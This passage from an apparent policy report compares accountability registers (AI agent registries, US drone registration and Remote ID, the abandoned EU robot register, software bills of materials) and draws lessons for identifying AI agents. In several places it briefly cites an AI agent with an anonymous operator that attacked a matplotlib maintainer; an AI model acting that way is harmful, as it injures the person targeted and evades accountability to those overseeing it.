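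Inside a company, someone can have the job of keeping a registry accurate. Google, for example, offers its cloud customers an agent registry, and users need an access role before they can look up an agent, according to Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint*. The organisation that keeps such a registry usually also employs the people who run the agents, so it can order them to correct an entry and can block agents that aren't listed. Registrants and users also already work together. The public UDDI directory lacked these conditions, which may explain why UDDI lasted longer as a product for internal use. Outsiders can't sample private registries the way Afsar sampled a public one, so it is hard to know how accurate they are.

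### Finding an agent and holding someone responsible

All of these directories, including UDDI, exist mainly to help customers find suppliers, and a customer who cannot find one supplier can choose another. An investigator has to find the particular agent involved in a harm, which may not be listed, so a directory could be useless for tracing harm even if every entry in it worked.

Investigators also search in a different direction from callers. A directory entry helps a caller find an agent or tool that accepts requests, whereas an investigator usually starts with something an agent did to somebody else. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer did not need a public address where other agents could call it, so its operator had no reason to publish a card. When one A2A agent sends a task to another, the request carries whatever credentials the recipient asks for, but *Law at the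 Speed of AI* notes that the protocol does not cover the legal relationship between the two organisations.

When an entry exists, it often leads only to an account. The matplotlib agent's anonymous operator controlled a GitHub account, which is all the MCP registry would have required for an entry. An agent card names an organisation, but the operator fills in the name. The owner of an ERC-8004 identity can transfer it to someone else, along with its reviews. An investigator would still need a link to a legal person, which separate legal and cryptographic schemes aim to provide.

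Dead entries also need to be treated differently for discovery than for accountability. A customer wants them gone, but an investigator may need to know who ran a server that disappeared last month. The MCP registry has a sensible compromise. When its maintainers remove a server, they normally mark it as deleted but keep its record available, so directories can hide the entry without destroying the evidence. Kraishan could detect the 370 changes of host only because the registry keeps old versions.

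## Drone registration in the United States

In December 2023, a drone hit a sightseeing helicopter over Daytona Beach, Florida, causing about $60,000 in damage, according to ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025). ASSURE is an alliance of universities that studies drones for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

The FAA had begun preparing for such accidents eight years earlier. In late 2015 it expected tens of thousands of drones to go to people who knew nothing about flight rules during the Christmas season. It wrote a registration rule in about three months and issued it on 16 December. The FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), which Congress had ordered, describes how the rule worked and includes a 2020 study by the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA).

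Owners of drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds (about 250 grams to 25 kilograms) had to register online with their name, postal address and email address, pay $5, and mark the aircraft with a registration number. They had to renew every three years. Hobbyists registered once and put the same number on every aircraft, while businesses registered each aircraft separately.

The website could issue numbers quickly, so the FAA avoided the backlog that had overwhelmed CB radio licensing. The $5 fee, which the FAA had charged for ordinary aircraft since 1966, does not seem to have put people off. Nobody NAPA interviewed thought it was a barrier. The rule's first serious problem was legal.

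### Taylor v. Huerta

Section 336 of a 2012 aviation law stated that the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". Under that law, a drone counted as a model aircraft if its owner flew it for fun and kept it in sight. John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued the FAA over its drone registration rule, arguing that Congress had forbidden such rules.

The FAA replied that much older statutes already required owners to register every aircraft. It had never enforced them against model aircraft, and it said it was now ending this leniency rather than making a new rule. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Taylor v. Huerta* (May 2017), finding that the FAA was imposing new duties on people who had never had to register. The court threw out the rule for hobbyists but left it in place for commercial drones.

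The FAA then offered to refund hobbyists the $5 and delete their records. That December, about seven months after the judgment, Congress restored the requirement in its annual defence bill. In 2018 it repealed section 336.

The rule failed because the FAA lacked the legal authority to make it. The court accepted that registration might make flying safer, and its decision did not depend on the fee, the data the FAA collected or how many people complied. Congress could therefore repair the rule without redesigning the register. The case is poor evidence that drone registration does not work, but it shows the risk of relying on old general powers to create a new register. One unwilling registrant can sue, and the agency may have to refund the fees and delete the records. An agency that set up an AI model registry without a clear statute would run the same risk.

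### Numbers that nobody could read

At first, owners could write the registration number inside the battery compartment. Since February 2019 the FAA has required it on the outside, but nobody on the ground can read it when the drone is 300 feet up. The number is useful mainly after a drone has crashed or once the police have found the person flying it.

In 2018 the FAA recorded 2,428 drone events and obtained information about the operator in only 77 of them, or about 3%. The FAA cautioned that most of these events were unconfirmed, since a pilot's report of a drone does not establish that it broke a rule. But even if only one report in ten concerned a real violation and all 77 known operators were violators, the FAA would have identified fewer than a third of the violators.

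The FAA's drone register held more than 1.5 million registrations by March 2020. More registrations would hardly have helped, because investigators usually had no registration number to look up. They had the same problem with CB radio operators who never gave their call signs. The National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA) concluded that registration was "necessary but not sufficient" for accountability and urged the FAA to speed up its work on an electronic identifier.

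### Remote ID

The FAA's Remote ID rule, published in January 2021, requires drones to broadcast their identity and position by radio while flying. Manufacturers had to build this feature into new drones from September 2022, and pilots had to comply a year later.

A drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts a unique identifier at least once a second, along with its position, altitude and speed, its operator's position, the time and whether it is in an emergency. The broadcast uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so a suitable phone nearby can receive it. The FAA keeps the register that links the identifier to an owner, and it can share the owner's details with police and security agencies. Hadfield and colleagues propose a similar separation of identifiers from owners' details for AI agents. The separation gives drone operators only limited privacy, because anyone who receives the broadcast can see where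 they are.

Owners of older or homebuilt drones can attach a broadcast module, which transmits the take-off point instead of the operator's current position. They can also move one module between aircraft, and its identifier then leads to the owner but not reliably to a particular aircraft. Drones without Remote ID may fly only at approved sites, which model-aircraft clubs and schools can ask the FAA to designate.

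The FAA originally proposed that drones also send their details over the internet to companies that would collect them. It dropped this requirement after public objections and because of technical difficulties. Broadcasting is cheaper, works without mobile coverage and does not depend on a central service that could fail. But a broadcast leaves no record unless a receiver is within range.

That range is often short. Two thirds of the messages ASSURE collected came from drones within a mile of a sensor. The researchers did not test detection at known distances, and many drones may have flown close to the sensors. But Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals are weak, buildings block them, and the rule sets no minimum range. Flights typically last less than 35 minutes, so police who respond to a complaint may arrive after the signal has gone. An agent ID would also be unavailable afterwards if an AI agent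 showed it only to services that kept no log.

A few days before operators' September 2023 deadline, the FAA also announced a grace period until 16 March 2024, because broadcast modules were scarce and it had yet to process many of the applications for approved sites. ASSURE detected 24 drones in December 2023 and 436 in August 2024. The researchers were still installing sensors, and people fly more in summer, so the increase should not be attributed to the end of the grace period.

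### The privacy challenge

Tyler Brennan, a drone pilot who owned a racing-drone shop, asked the same appeals court to strike down Remote ID. He argued that it forced pilots to reveal their location without a warrant and so violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), the court upheld the rule, mainly because drones normally fly where other people can see them, so pilots generally cannot expect their location during a flight to be private. The required broadcast also ends with the flight and does not contain the pilot's name.

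The court judged the rule as written and left room for a later case about how officials used the data, for example if they stored broadcasts to build a history of someone's movements. Its reasoning also depends on drones being visible in public airspace, so it would not automatically extend to an identifier for an AI agent that works inside its owner's email and bank accounts.

### How many owners register

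The FAA tracks new registrations every week, but when NAPA asked for the share of owners who had registered, it had no regular measure to offer. It did have an estimate based on surveys and market research. From these it concluded that hobbyists owned 40% more drones than there were hobby registrations, which in early 2020 meant a gap of 440,000 drones:

1,100,000 × 0.40 = 440,000

The FAA attributed half of the gap to registered hobbyists who owned more than one drone, and between a quarter and a half to people who had not registered. That implies 110,000 to 220,000 unregistered drones, roughly 6% to 11% of an estimated 1.94 million hobby and commercial drones.

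These figures are uncertain. Manufacturers keep their unit sales secret, and one of the surveys covered only members of a model-aircraft association. The result also depends heavily on how many drones each hobbyist owns, and an average of 1.4 per registered hobbyist would account for the entire gap. In FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Survey Report 2024*, hobby registrants who called themselves drone operators owned 1.6 aircraft on average, and those who called themselves model-aircraft operators owned 13.8. These averages may include aircraft too light to need registration, and only 26% of the hobbyists invited to the survey responded, so the averages are not reliable enough to correct the 2020 estimate. But they suggest either that the gap contained few unregistered drones or that Americans owned more drones than the FAA thought.

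The FAA assumed that every owner of a commercial drone had complied. NAPA doubted this, because the FAA had put commercial sales in 2016 alone at more than 600,000, but only about 400,000 commercial drones were registered in 2020. This comparison is also weak, because the sales figure comes from the December 2015 rule and so must have been a forecast.

The number of registrations has since fallen well below a million, according to ASSURE and the trade publication DroneXL (2026):

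| Date | Hobby registrations | Commercial registrations | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| March 2020 | 1,117,900 | 441,709 | NAPA |
| April 2025 | 456,169 | 415,095 | ASSURE |
| November 2025 | 371,334 | 453,635 | DroneXL |

Hobby registrations fell by two thirds in less than six years. Some people will have given up flying and let their registrations lapse, and ASSURE suspects that the FAA changed its counting method around the end of 2022. Many buyers have also chosen drones that weigh just under 0.55 pounds, which they don't have to register if they fly them only for fun. About a third of the drones that ASSURE could sort by weight were in this lightest class.

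None of these explanations involves breaking the rule, but DroneXL believes that many hobbyists either don't know about registration or don't bother with it. Neither the totals nor the FAA's fleet forecasts can show how much each cause contributed. The forecasts for 2025 range from about 583,000 to 1.87 million hobby drones.

The FAA rarely fines owners who fail to register their drones. It has the power to do so, which the FCC lacked over unlicensed CB operators, but it usually just explains the requirement. It saves fines for serious cases, such as flights that interfere with other aircraft or take place near large crowds. Between October 2014 and December 2019 it carried out 740 drone investigations, which led to 609 counselling sessions. Over the same period it imposed 67 fines for drone violations of all kinds.

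### Evidence from radio sensors

Unlike surveys of owners, ASSURE's study recorded real flights. The researchers detected more than 3,200 drones between November 2023 and November 2024, using seven sensors in Daytona Beach and four places in Indiana. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) calls the work a "large-scale look at real-world drone activity". The researchers could not calculate what share of drones complied, because the sensors detected only drones that were broadcasting Remote ID.

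According to FAA records cited in the study, about 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of hobby registrations listed Remote ID equipment in April 2025. These figures do not measure how many drones were broadcasting. An owner might fly a new drone with working Remote ID without updating the registration, or might list a drone and then not fly it. ASSURE thought it highly likely that the records lagged behind the equipment in use.

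This lag can prevent police from tracing a drone. Owners have to add the serial number of the drone or broadcast module to the registration themselves. If they don't, an officer can receive a valid broadcast and find no matching owner. In the April 2025 figures, half of the commercial registrations and more than two thirds of the hobby ones apparently listed no Remote ID equipment. The failure rate for actual broadcasts is probably lower, because many of those entries must be for old drones that cannot broadcast.

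The US registration rule did not originally require hobbyists to provide serial numbers. NAPA's comparison of national systems shows that Canada was already collecting each drone's make, model and serial number, while the US hobby register held only the owner's contact details. The FAA therefore had to ask existing registrants to complete their records.

A readable identifier can also fail to reveal a drone's owner if the drone did not have to be registered. In February 2024, a drone broadcasting its serial number hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis and fell 658 feet to the ground. ASSURE's researchers could tell from the serial number that it was a DJI Mini 3, which weighs about 249 grams. People who fly drones that light only for fun do not have to register them, so the FAA may have had no record of the owner.

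ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, a larger project that began in November 2024, combines detections with registration, survey and air-traffic data. It used 166 sensors at 64 locations, according to DroneXL, but Remote ID sensors miss any drone that does not broadcast. To measure non-compliance, researchers would have to put radar or another independent detector beside the Remote ID sensors and count the drones that only the second device picked up. Even this count would be imperfect, because radar has trouble detecting small, low-flying drones.

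The newer project has, however, produced some evidence about drones that do identify themselves. The FAA publishes maps showing how high it can readily approve drone flights near airports. DroneXL reports that 58% of the detected flights in the mapped areas went above those altitudes. Some of the pilots probably had special permission, which a broadcast does not reveal. Even so, the figure gives little reason to think that broadcasting an identity is enough to make pilots follow the rules.

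### Police access to the records

Even if an officer receives a drone's broadcast and the register has a matching entry, the officer still needs access to that entry. In 2020, local police could not search the register directly and had to call one of 13 liaison agents. The FAA said it had to protect the details of children who had registered. Until September 2023, the FAA's privacy notice also generally limited sharing to cases connected with the agency's own enforcement.

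GAO (now the Government Accountability Office) reviewed the arrangements again after Remote ID was introduced. *Drones* (2024) reports that the state, local and tribal police agencies GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID and had received no FAA guidance on using it. There were now 25 liaison agents for the whole country, who also worked on matters such as drug smuggling by air and typically answered requests within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said relying on these agents would significantly delay a response. One big-city police department had expected direct access once Remote ID became compulsory.

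GAO interviewed 23 law enforcement and drone organisations, which it chose partly because they had sat on FAA committees. The sample cannot show what share of police forces were unprepared, but organisations with links to the FAA, if anything, probably knew more about Remote ID than the average small-town force.

GAO made four recommendations and has closed two of them. In January 2026 the FAA showed that it had built DiSCVR, an interface through which authorised users can look up a drone's registration, compliance and flight permission. Parts of the Department of Homeland Security can use it under an agreement with the FAA. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, opted out and has no direct access.

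GAO closed the recommendation to help local police on weaker evidence. In April 2026 the FAA gave GAO slides from a March conference in Virginia where FAA staff had demonstrated an application for looking up registration data. The FAA has evidently started to explain the system, but the demonstration doesn't prove that patrol officers use it.

The other two recommendations remain open. One is for Homeland Security to produce a plan and timetable for its own Remote ID app, which the department had expected to settle by August 2025. The other is for the FAA to explain how it will provide live, networked data on drones. In May 2026 the FAA answered that a forthcoming rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight would address this. Such a network could record flights that no receiver on the ground picks up, which is part of what the FAA gave up in 2021.

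### The case for the register

The FAA has had more success using the register to contact owners than to trace them. NAPA judged its emails to owners about temporary flight bans during wildfires and major sporting events a success. The FAA also draws the sample for its annual survey from the register. In early 2025 it invited 97,857 registrants by email, and about 24% responded. Of those who did not respond, 4.2% had unreachable addresses. That is about 3% of everyone invited, compared with 15% in GAO's CB survey.

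A working email address does not prove that the registrant's name is genuine, and NAPA pointed out that someone with bad intentions could enter false details. The FAA's categories are not very reliable either. Of the commercial registrants who answered the survey, 36% had flown only for fun that year and another 8% had not flown at all. Still, the FAA can reach most people on its list, so it can use the list to send warnings.

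Justice Department officials suggested that Remote ID might also help the FBI separate registered drones at a large event from unregistered ones that could have a criminal purpose. Police could then quickly rule out the harmless drones and concentrate on the rest, so the register would be useful even if no criminals registered. This works best when nearly all law-abiding owners comply. If many hobbyists fly old drones with no Remote ID, a missing signal is weak evidence of a pilot's intentions.

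Manufacturers offer the best hope of wider compliance with Remote ID. The Chinese company DJI made more than 96% of the drones in the newer ASSURE data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. The data exclude drones that don't broadcast, and DroneXL puts DJI's share of sales lower, at 76% to 90%. By either figure, most new drones have Remote ID because DJI builds it in, even if their owners have never heard of the rule. In the FAA's records from April 2025, about four fifths of the registrations with Remote ID were for drones that had it built in.

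A manufacturer can install an identifier in a drone but does not know who will buy it. In 2015 the FAA considered making shops register each buyer, but dropped the idea because manufacturers and retailers found it too onerous. The manufacturers promised to support registration, but NAPA found that very few mentioned the requirement on or inside the box. AI companies could likewise attach an ID to every agent automatically, but someone would still have to link each ID to the person or firm responsible for the agent.

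NAPA recommended that the FAA consider a software lock that would keep a drone on the ground until its owner confirmed that they had registered and passed a safety test. Some manufacturers already had the technology. The FAA declined in 2021, saying it would need a new regulation and had not decided whether to write one.

If the lock only required owners to tick a box, it would remind honest buyers to register but wouldn't stop anyone else. A lock that checked the drone's serial number against the register would be much stronger, and it would also lead owners to add the serial numbers now missing from the register. It would not cover homebuilt drones or stop owners who know how to alter the software, and people planning to do harm would have the strongest reason to build their own drone or alter the software.

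## The European robot register that was never built

The FAA began registering drones when Americans were already buying them in large numbers. The European Parliament tried to act at an earlier stage with robots. It called for an EU register of advanced robots on 16 February 2017, when by its own account many uses of robots were still experimental, but the register was never built.

Parliament cannot start EU legislation itself, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to draft a law. The Commission may decline but must give reasons, according to Insurance Journal (2017). Parliament's legal affairs committee had set up a working group on robots in January 2015. Its draft report already covered registration, according to Digital Watch's *Draft report of the European Parliament proposes ‘civil law rules’ for robots*. Parliament passed the final text easily, though accounts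 of the vote differ. Parltrack, a website that follows EU procedures, records 451 votes to 138, while EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) gives 396 in favour.

### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) called for a "comprehensive Union system of registration of advanced robots", limited to the categories that needed it, and left the Commission to choose those categories. It also asked the Commission to consider creating an EU agency for robotics and AI, which could run the register if it was created. *New laws needed for robots* (Mańko, 2017), a summary for the public from Parliament's research service, treats that role as settled.

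Parliament gave "traceability" as the register's purpose, but it also wanted the register to show who would pay for damage. It worried about robots that learn from experience and then do something nobody programmed or foresaw. Under existing law, a victim could claim from the manufacturer by proving that a defect caused the damage, or from someone who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. Parliament feared that both routes might fail if a robot was sufficiently autonomous.

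It suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a compensation fund for damage that no policy covered. Each robot would have its own registration number, which anyone dealing with the robot could use to find out which fund covered it, who had paid into the fund and the limits on the fund's liability for property damage. A cyclist knocked over by a delivery robot, for example, could look up the number and claim from the fund without first working out whether a sensor, the software or the owner's instructions had caused the crash.

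Parliament did not specify how she would get the number. It might have been painted on the robot or sent by radio, or she might have had to ask the owner. CB licences and early drone registration had both failed at this step.

The plan did give people a reason to join, unlike CB licensing, which made licensed operators easier to fine. Parliament asked the Commission to consider limiting the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to a fund, so a robot maker who joined might have owed less after an accident. Victims would have borne part of the cost of that limit. Parliament restricted this by insisting that, except for property damage, the law should not reduce compensation merely because a robot had caused the harm.

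Only part of this was a firm request. The annex, which set out what the new law should contain, included the register, compulsory insurance and a fund. The link between a robot's number and its fund appeared only in a list of options for the Commission to explore. The last option on that list was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", legally responsible for the damage they caused.

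Industry immediately objected to more than electronic personality. In a statement carried by The Robot Report, a trade publication, the industry association EUnited Robotics said that compulsory insurance, a fund and a "complicated system of registration" would impose huge costs on small firms. Insurers did not want a blanket duty to insure robots either. Their trade body, Insurance Europe, said that compulsory cover works only under certain conditions, such as having enough data on past claims, according to EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017). Insurers had little such data for robots that were hardly in use, and a register that points victims to an insurer is of little help if insurers can't price the policies.

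### The Commission's reply and the open letter

The Commission responded on 16 May 2017. According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, the Commission announced work on product liability and safety, certification and insurance schemes for autonomous cars, and research funding. Cars were an easy place to start, since European countries already register them and require insurance. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) records that more than two years later the Commission had still not proposed the law that Parliament wanted.

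Meanwhile, electronic personality had become a separate controversy. In March 2018, Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter to the Commission. She explained in SIDO Lyon's *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018) that the Commission was drafting an AI strategy that could include legal personality for robots. More than 150 experts had signed by mid-April, according to Euronews (2018), and the total eventually reached 285, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025).

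The letter argued that giving robots legal personhood modelled on that of human beings might give them rights that conflict with human rights law. It also disputed the premise that nobody could be held liable for an autonomous robot. The signatories thought science fiction and press announcements had misled Parliament into "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*.

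One signatory explained their reasons in RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), after a seminar at Utrecht University. At the seminar, the lawyer Sybe de Vries had asked whether the EU had the power to grant robots legal personality. His doubt concerned personality and a new body of civil law, not a list of robots, so it differs from the lack of legal power that defeated the FAA's rule for hobbyists in *Taylor v. Huerta*.

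An expert group appointed by the Commission then concluded that legal personality for robots was unnecessary and that adjusting existing liability rules would be enough, according to Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments' regarding liability*.

### Rejected or lapsed

The European Parliament itself changed course on 20 October 2020. By 626 votes to 25, it adopted the resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which asked for a law on the liability of "operators", the people and firms that control the risk from an AI system and benefit from it or keep it running. The resolution's 28 paragraphs include no request for a register of robots.

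| Idea | 2017 resolution | 2020 liability resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Register of robots | Requested for categories the Commission would choose | No request |
| Compulsory insurance | Requested | Requested for operators of listed high-risk systems |
| Compensation fund | Requested, with contributions from makers, owners or users | Opposed if publicly funded |
| Legal personality | To be explored for the long run | Judged unnecessary |

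Parliament thus rejected electronic personality three years after raising it. It is less clear whether Parliament also rejected the compensation fund, because its 2020 text opposed public money and the 2017 fund would have relied on contributors. The proposal for a register seems to have lapsed. Parliament asked for the register once and did not press the request, and the Commission moved on to other work. The National Law Review's account of the Commission's reply leaves it unclear whether the Commission gave reasons for omitting the register.

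Governments can learn much less from a proposal that lapsed than from one that officials elsewhere rejected, because officials have usually examined an idea before rejecting it and have reasons others can learn from. The European case is therefore weak evidence that a robot register would have failed, since nobody found out what it would cost or who would use it.

The laws that followed took a different approach. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) describes a piecemeal response made up mainly of the AI Act, which sets duties according to risk, and a new Machinery Regulation, which applies in full from 2027. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks before selling it, and an outside body must check their work for some riskier types. This resembles the FCC's decision to stop licensing CB operators but keep its rules for equipment. The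 AI Act also created an EU database of high-risk AI systems, but the database lists systems rather than individual machines and does not connect them to an insurer or fund.

### Was electronic personality to blame?

There is little evidence in the documents that electronic personality, the most notorious idea in the resolution, is why the register was never built. Parliament listed the registration number and electronic personality as separate options. Although an electronic person would probably have needed an entry in some register, much as a company does, a robot could have had a number and an insurance policy while remaining its owner's property, as a car does.

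The Commission had also set out its priorities ten months before Nevejans wrote her letter, so the letter could not have shaped them. The controversy over electronic persons may have done some damage by making the whole resolution look fanciful, but EUnited Robotics had complained about the cost of registration itself, which had nothing to do with electronic persons.

### Existing law

In 2017 Parliament said that existing liability law would not be enough for the new generation of robots. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Kalogeraki, 2017) reports that one reply to Parliament's request, in the debate the day before the vote, was that EU law already applied to robots. By 2020 Parliament had moved much closer to this view. It called the existing regimes "well-functioning" and said that the EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets people claim against the makers of defective products, had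 worked for over 30 years.

But Parliament still thought existing law needed changes. It wanted to revise the directive for the digital world and make operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, which means that a victim would not have to prove fault. If a system had several operators, the victim could claim the full amount from any one of them, and that operator could then recover shares from the others.

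These changes would have served much of the register's purpose. A cyclist hit by a delivery robot would need to find only one operator, and Parliament expected the operator to be "in many cases the first visible contact point". That assumption is reasonable for a robot in a hospital corridor but fails for something like the matplotlib agent, whose operator was anonymous. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove fault, but she still has to identify the operator to bring a claim. Parliament acknowledged the problem of untraceable wrongdoers such as hackers, and thought that additional liability rules might be necessary for them.

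### Too few robots

The documents agree most closely that robots were scarce. In 2017 Parliament noted that robot sales had grown by an average of 17% a year between 2010 and 2014, and by 29% in 2014 alone. But car-parts suppliers and the electronics industry drove that growth, and their robots work mostly in factories, where an injured employee already knows whose robot it was. The register would have been more useful for robots used around strangers, and the sales figures did not show how many of those there were.

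EUnited Robotics did not expect any robot within 10 to 15 years to be so autonomous that no person or company could be held accountable for it. In 2020 Parliament wanted compulsory insurance for technology that it described as "still very rare", and it admitted that the discussion was mostly about the future. In 2024 Mahler found that robots had spread through public and social spaces more slowly than people had expected in 2017.

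None of these sources shows that the Commission dropped the register for this reason, but they help explain why nobody fought for it. There were not many unidentified robots, and the firms that would have had to register were already complaining.

### Defining a class before it exists

Parliament also had no workable definition of the robots it wanted to register. It used "advanced" and "smart" more or less interchangeably. It asked the Commission to write a definition under which a smart robot would gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapt its behaviour to its surroundings, have at least a minor physical form and not be alive. The main text made the ability to learn optional, but the annex listed it without calling it optional and left out the condition about not being alive.

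A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a living room and steers around the furniture meets every compulsory test in the main text. If learning were also compulsory, a software update might move the same cleaner onto or off the register.

Autonomy was just as hard to define. Parliament defined it as the ability to take decisions and carry them out independently of outside control or influence. The RENFORCE Blog post objected that even the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation with fixed rules, could be said to take decisions, and that no robot is free from its builder's influence.

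Mahler notes that the term "smart robot" in theory covers cars, drones, medical robots and personal service robots, but has still not entered EU legislation. The Machinery Regulation does not use the word "robot". It covers machinery in general and adds requirements for machines whose behaviour can evolve by itself or that operate with some autonomy. In 2020 Parliament also gave up on a general definition of the machines that mattered most and instead proposed an exhaustive list of high-risk systems, which the Commission would review at least every six months.

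The difficulty of defining a robot was an obstacle, but it probably didn't make a register impossible. The FAA's drone registration threshold of 0.55 pounds is crude, but anyone can apply it with a kitchen scale. The Commission could have started with delivery robots above a certain weight and added other categories as they appeared. There is no sign that it tried this and failed.

The requirement of a physical form would have caused more trouble later. Parliament had foreseen machines that choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms and conclude contracts, which fairly describes some AI agents today. But its 2017 criteria for a smart robot excluded anything that was only software. A register built to those criteria could have covered robot vacuum cleaners but not the agent that attacked matplotlib's maintainer. The European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence,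 robotics and related technologies* (2020), adopted on the same day as the liability resolution, asked for rules on software, algorithms and data as well as robots.

People who design a register for machines that do not yet exist have to guess which features will matter, and Parliament guessed that the dangerous machines would have physical bodies. Rules for AI agents could go wrong in the same way if they depend on how autonomous an agent is or how it is built. Chan and colleagues' suggestion to start with agents that move money or contact people carries less of this risk. A bank can see that a piece of software has requested a transfer and ask for an ID without deciding whether the software is "smart".

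## Software bills of materials: produced on demand, seldom used

The European Parliament wanted one registration number for each robot. Software is harder to divide into units because most programs contain many components that other people wrote. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1,143 such components per project in 1,000 popular JavaScript projects.

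A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Under the US government's first guidance, from 2021, it should give each component's name, version, supplier and unique identifier, and show which components include which others. It should also record who made the list and when.

An SBOM is an inventory of one product's components, and no government has built a central register of SBOMs. A software producer makes the file, then posts it, sends it to customers or keeps it. A buyer who wants something like a register has to collect the files and search them. SBOMs are therefore only partly comparable to drone or radio registration. But developers would write most of the entries in a model registry, just as software producers write SBOMs, so SBOMs give some idea of how accurate such records are when their authors have little reason to hide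 anything.

### Searching for Log4j

In December 2021, programmers learned of a serious flaw in Log4j, a free Java component that records what a program does. An attacker could take over a server by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text, sometimes just by typing it into a login form. A huge number of products contained Log4j, often because another component used it, so many buyers did not know they had it.

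The public warning lists the component and its affected versions, which are most of those from 2.0 to 2.14.1. A hospital that runs 200 Java products and holds an SBOM for each could search the files for those versions of the component and get a list of suspect products within minutes. Its staff could then disconnect the most exposed ones and ask the suppliers for fixes. Without SBOMs, they would have to write to every supplier and wait.

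In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also says that a buyer should be able to conclude that a new flaw does not affect a product if the SBOM doesn't list the flawed component. This works only if the SBOM is complete, because an omission would falsely reassure the buyer.

### US policy, 2021 to 2026

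The policy began seven months before the Log4j flaw became public. In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), which told officials to write security guidance for software the government buys. The guidance was to cover giving the purchaser an SBOM for each product, directly or on a public website. In July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published the minimum elements an SBOM should contain.

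Bhuiyan and colleagues write that the order mandated SBOMs in federal procurement, but agencies never had to collect one for every product. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, put the order into practice with memorandum M-22-18. OMB (2022) relied mainly on attestation, a supplier's signed statement that something is true. Every producer had to attest that it followed secure development practices, while agencies would obtain SBOMs only "as needed", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Going Hard on Software*.

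An attestation describes how a company works, and an SBOM describes what its product contains. A federal agency could therefore collect every form the policy required and still not know which of the products it used contained Log4j.

In June 2023, a companion memorandum, M-23-16, gave producers more time. CISA finished a common attestation form in 2024 and opened an online repository for it, the closest the programme came to a central register. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) dates the government-wide process to 2024.

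In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), which would have written the attestation process into the federal procurement rules. President Trump withdrew that instruction in June through Executive Order 14306. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), many in the industry took this as a sign that his administration disliked the attestation form.

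On 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew both memoranda. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) described the old policy as "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real security. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of the software and hardware they use, but each agency now decides what assurance to ask of suppliers. It may keep using the form and may write contracts that require a producer to supply a current SBOM on request.

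This changed less for SBOMs than it seems to, because they were already optional under M-22-18. The main loss was the common procedure, and Morrison Foerster expects the ad hoc approach to create more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government.

OMB gave no figures for the cost or the benefit of the old policy. Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry body SAFECode, disputed the complaint that it was burdensome. He wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements and produce the evidence anyway. Smaller producers without such programmes may have found the form harder. "Unproven" is a fairer criticism, but the common form had been in use for less than two years, which was hardly long enough to show whether it worked.

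### The European Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in the technical documentation for most hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. This requirement applies from 11 December 2027, along with most of the Act's others. A duty to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting has applied since 11 September 2026. The maximum fine for breaking the main security requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

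Regulators can ask a manufacturer for its SBOM, but the Act does not require the manufacturer to publish it or give it to customers. A hospital searching for the next Log4j would therefore benefit directly from the European rule only if its suppliers shared their SBOMs, either by choice or under contract. The hospital may benefit indirectly, because manufacturers must also deal with flaws in their products and can search their own SBOMs to find them.

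The Act also requires an SBOM to cover at least the top-level dependencies, which are the components that a product's developers chose themselves. An SBOM can therefore leave out transitive dependencies, the components that those components rely on, and Log4j was often one of these. The US minimum elements of 2021 also required only the top level. In the 2026 version, CISA asks for every layer, but the guidance is voluntary.

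### Few projects publish one

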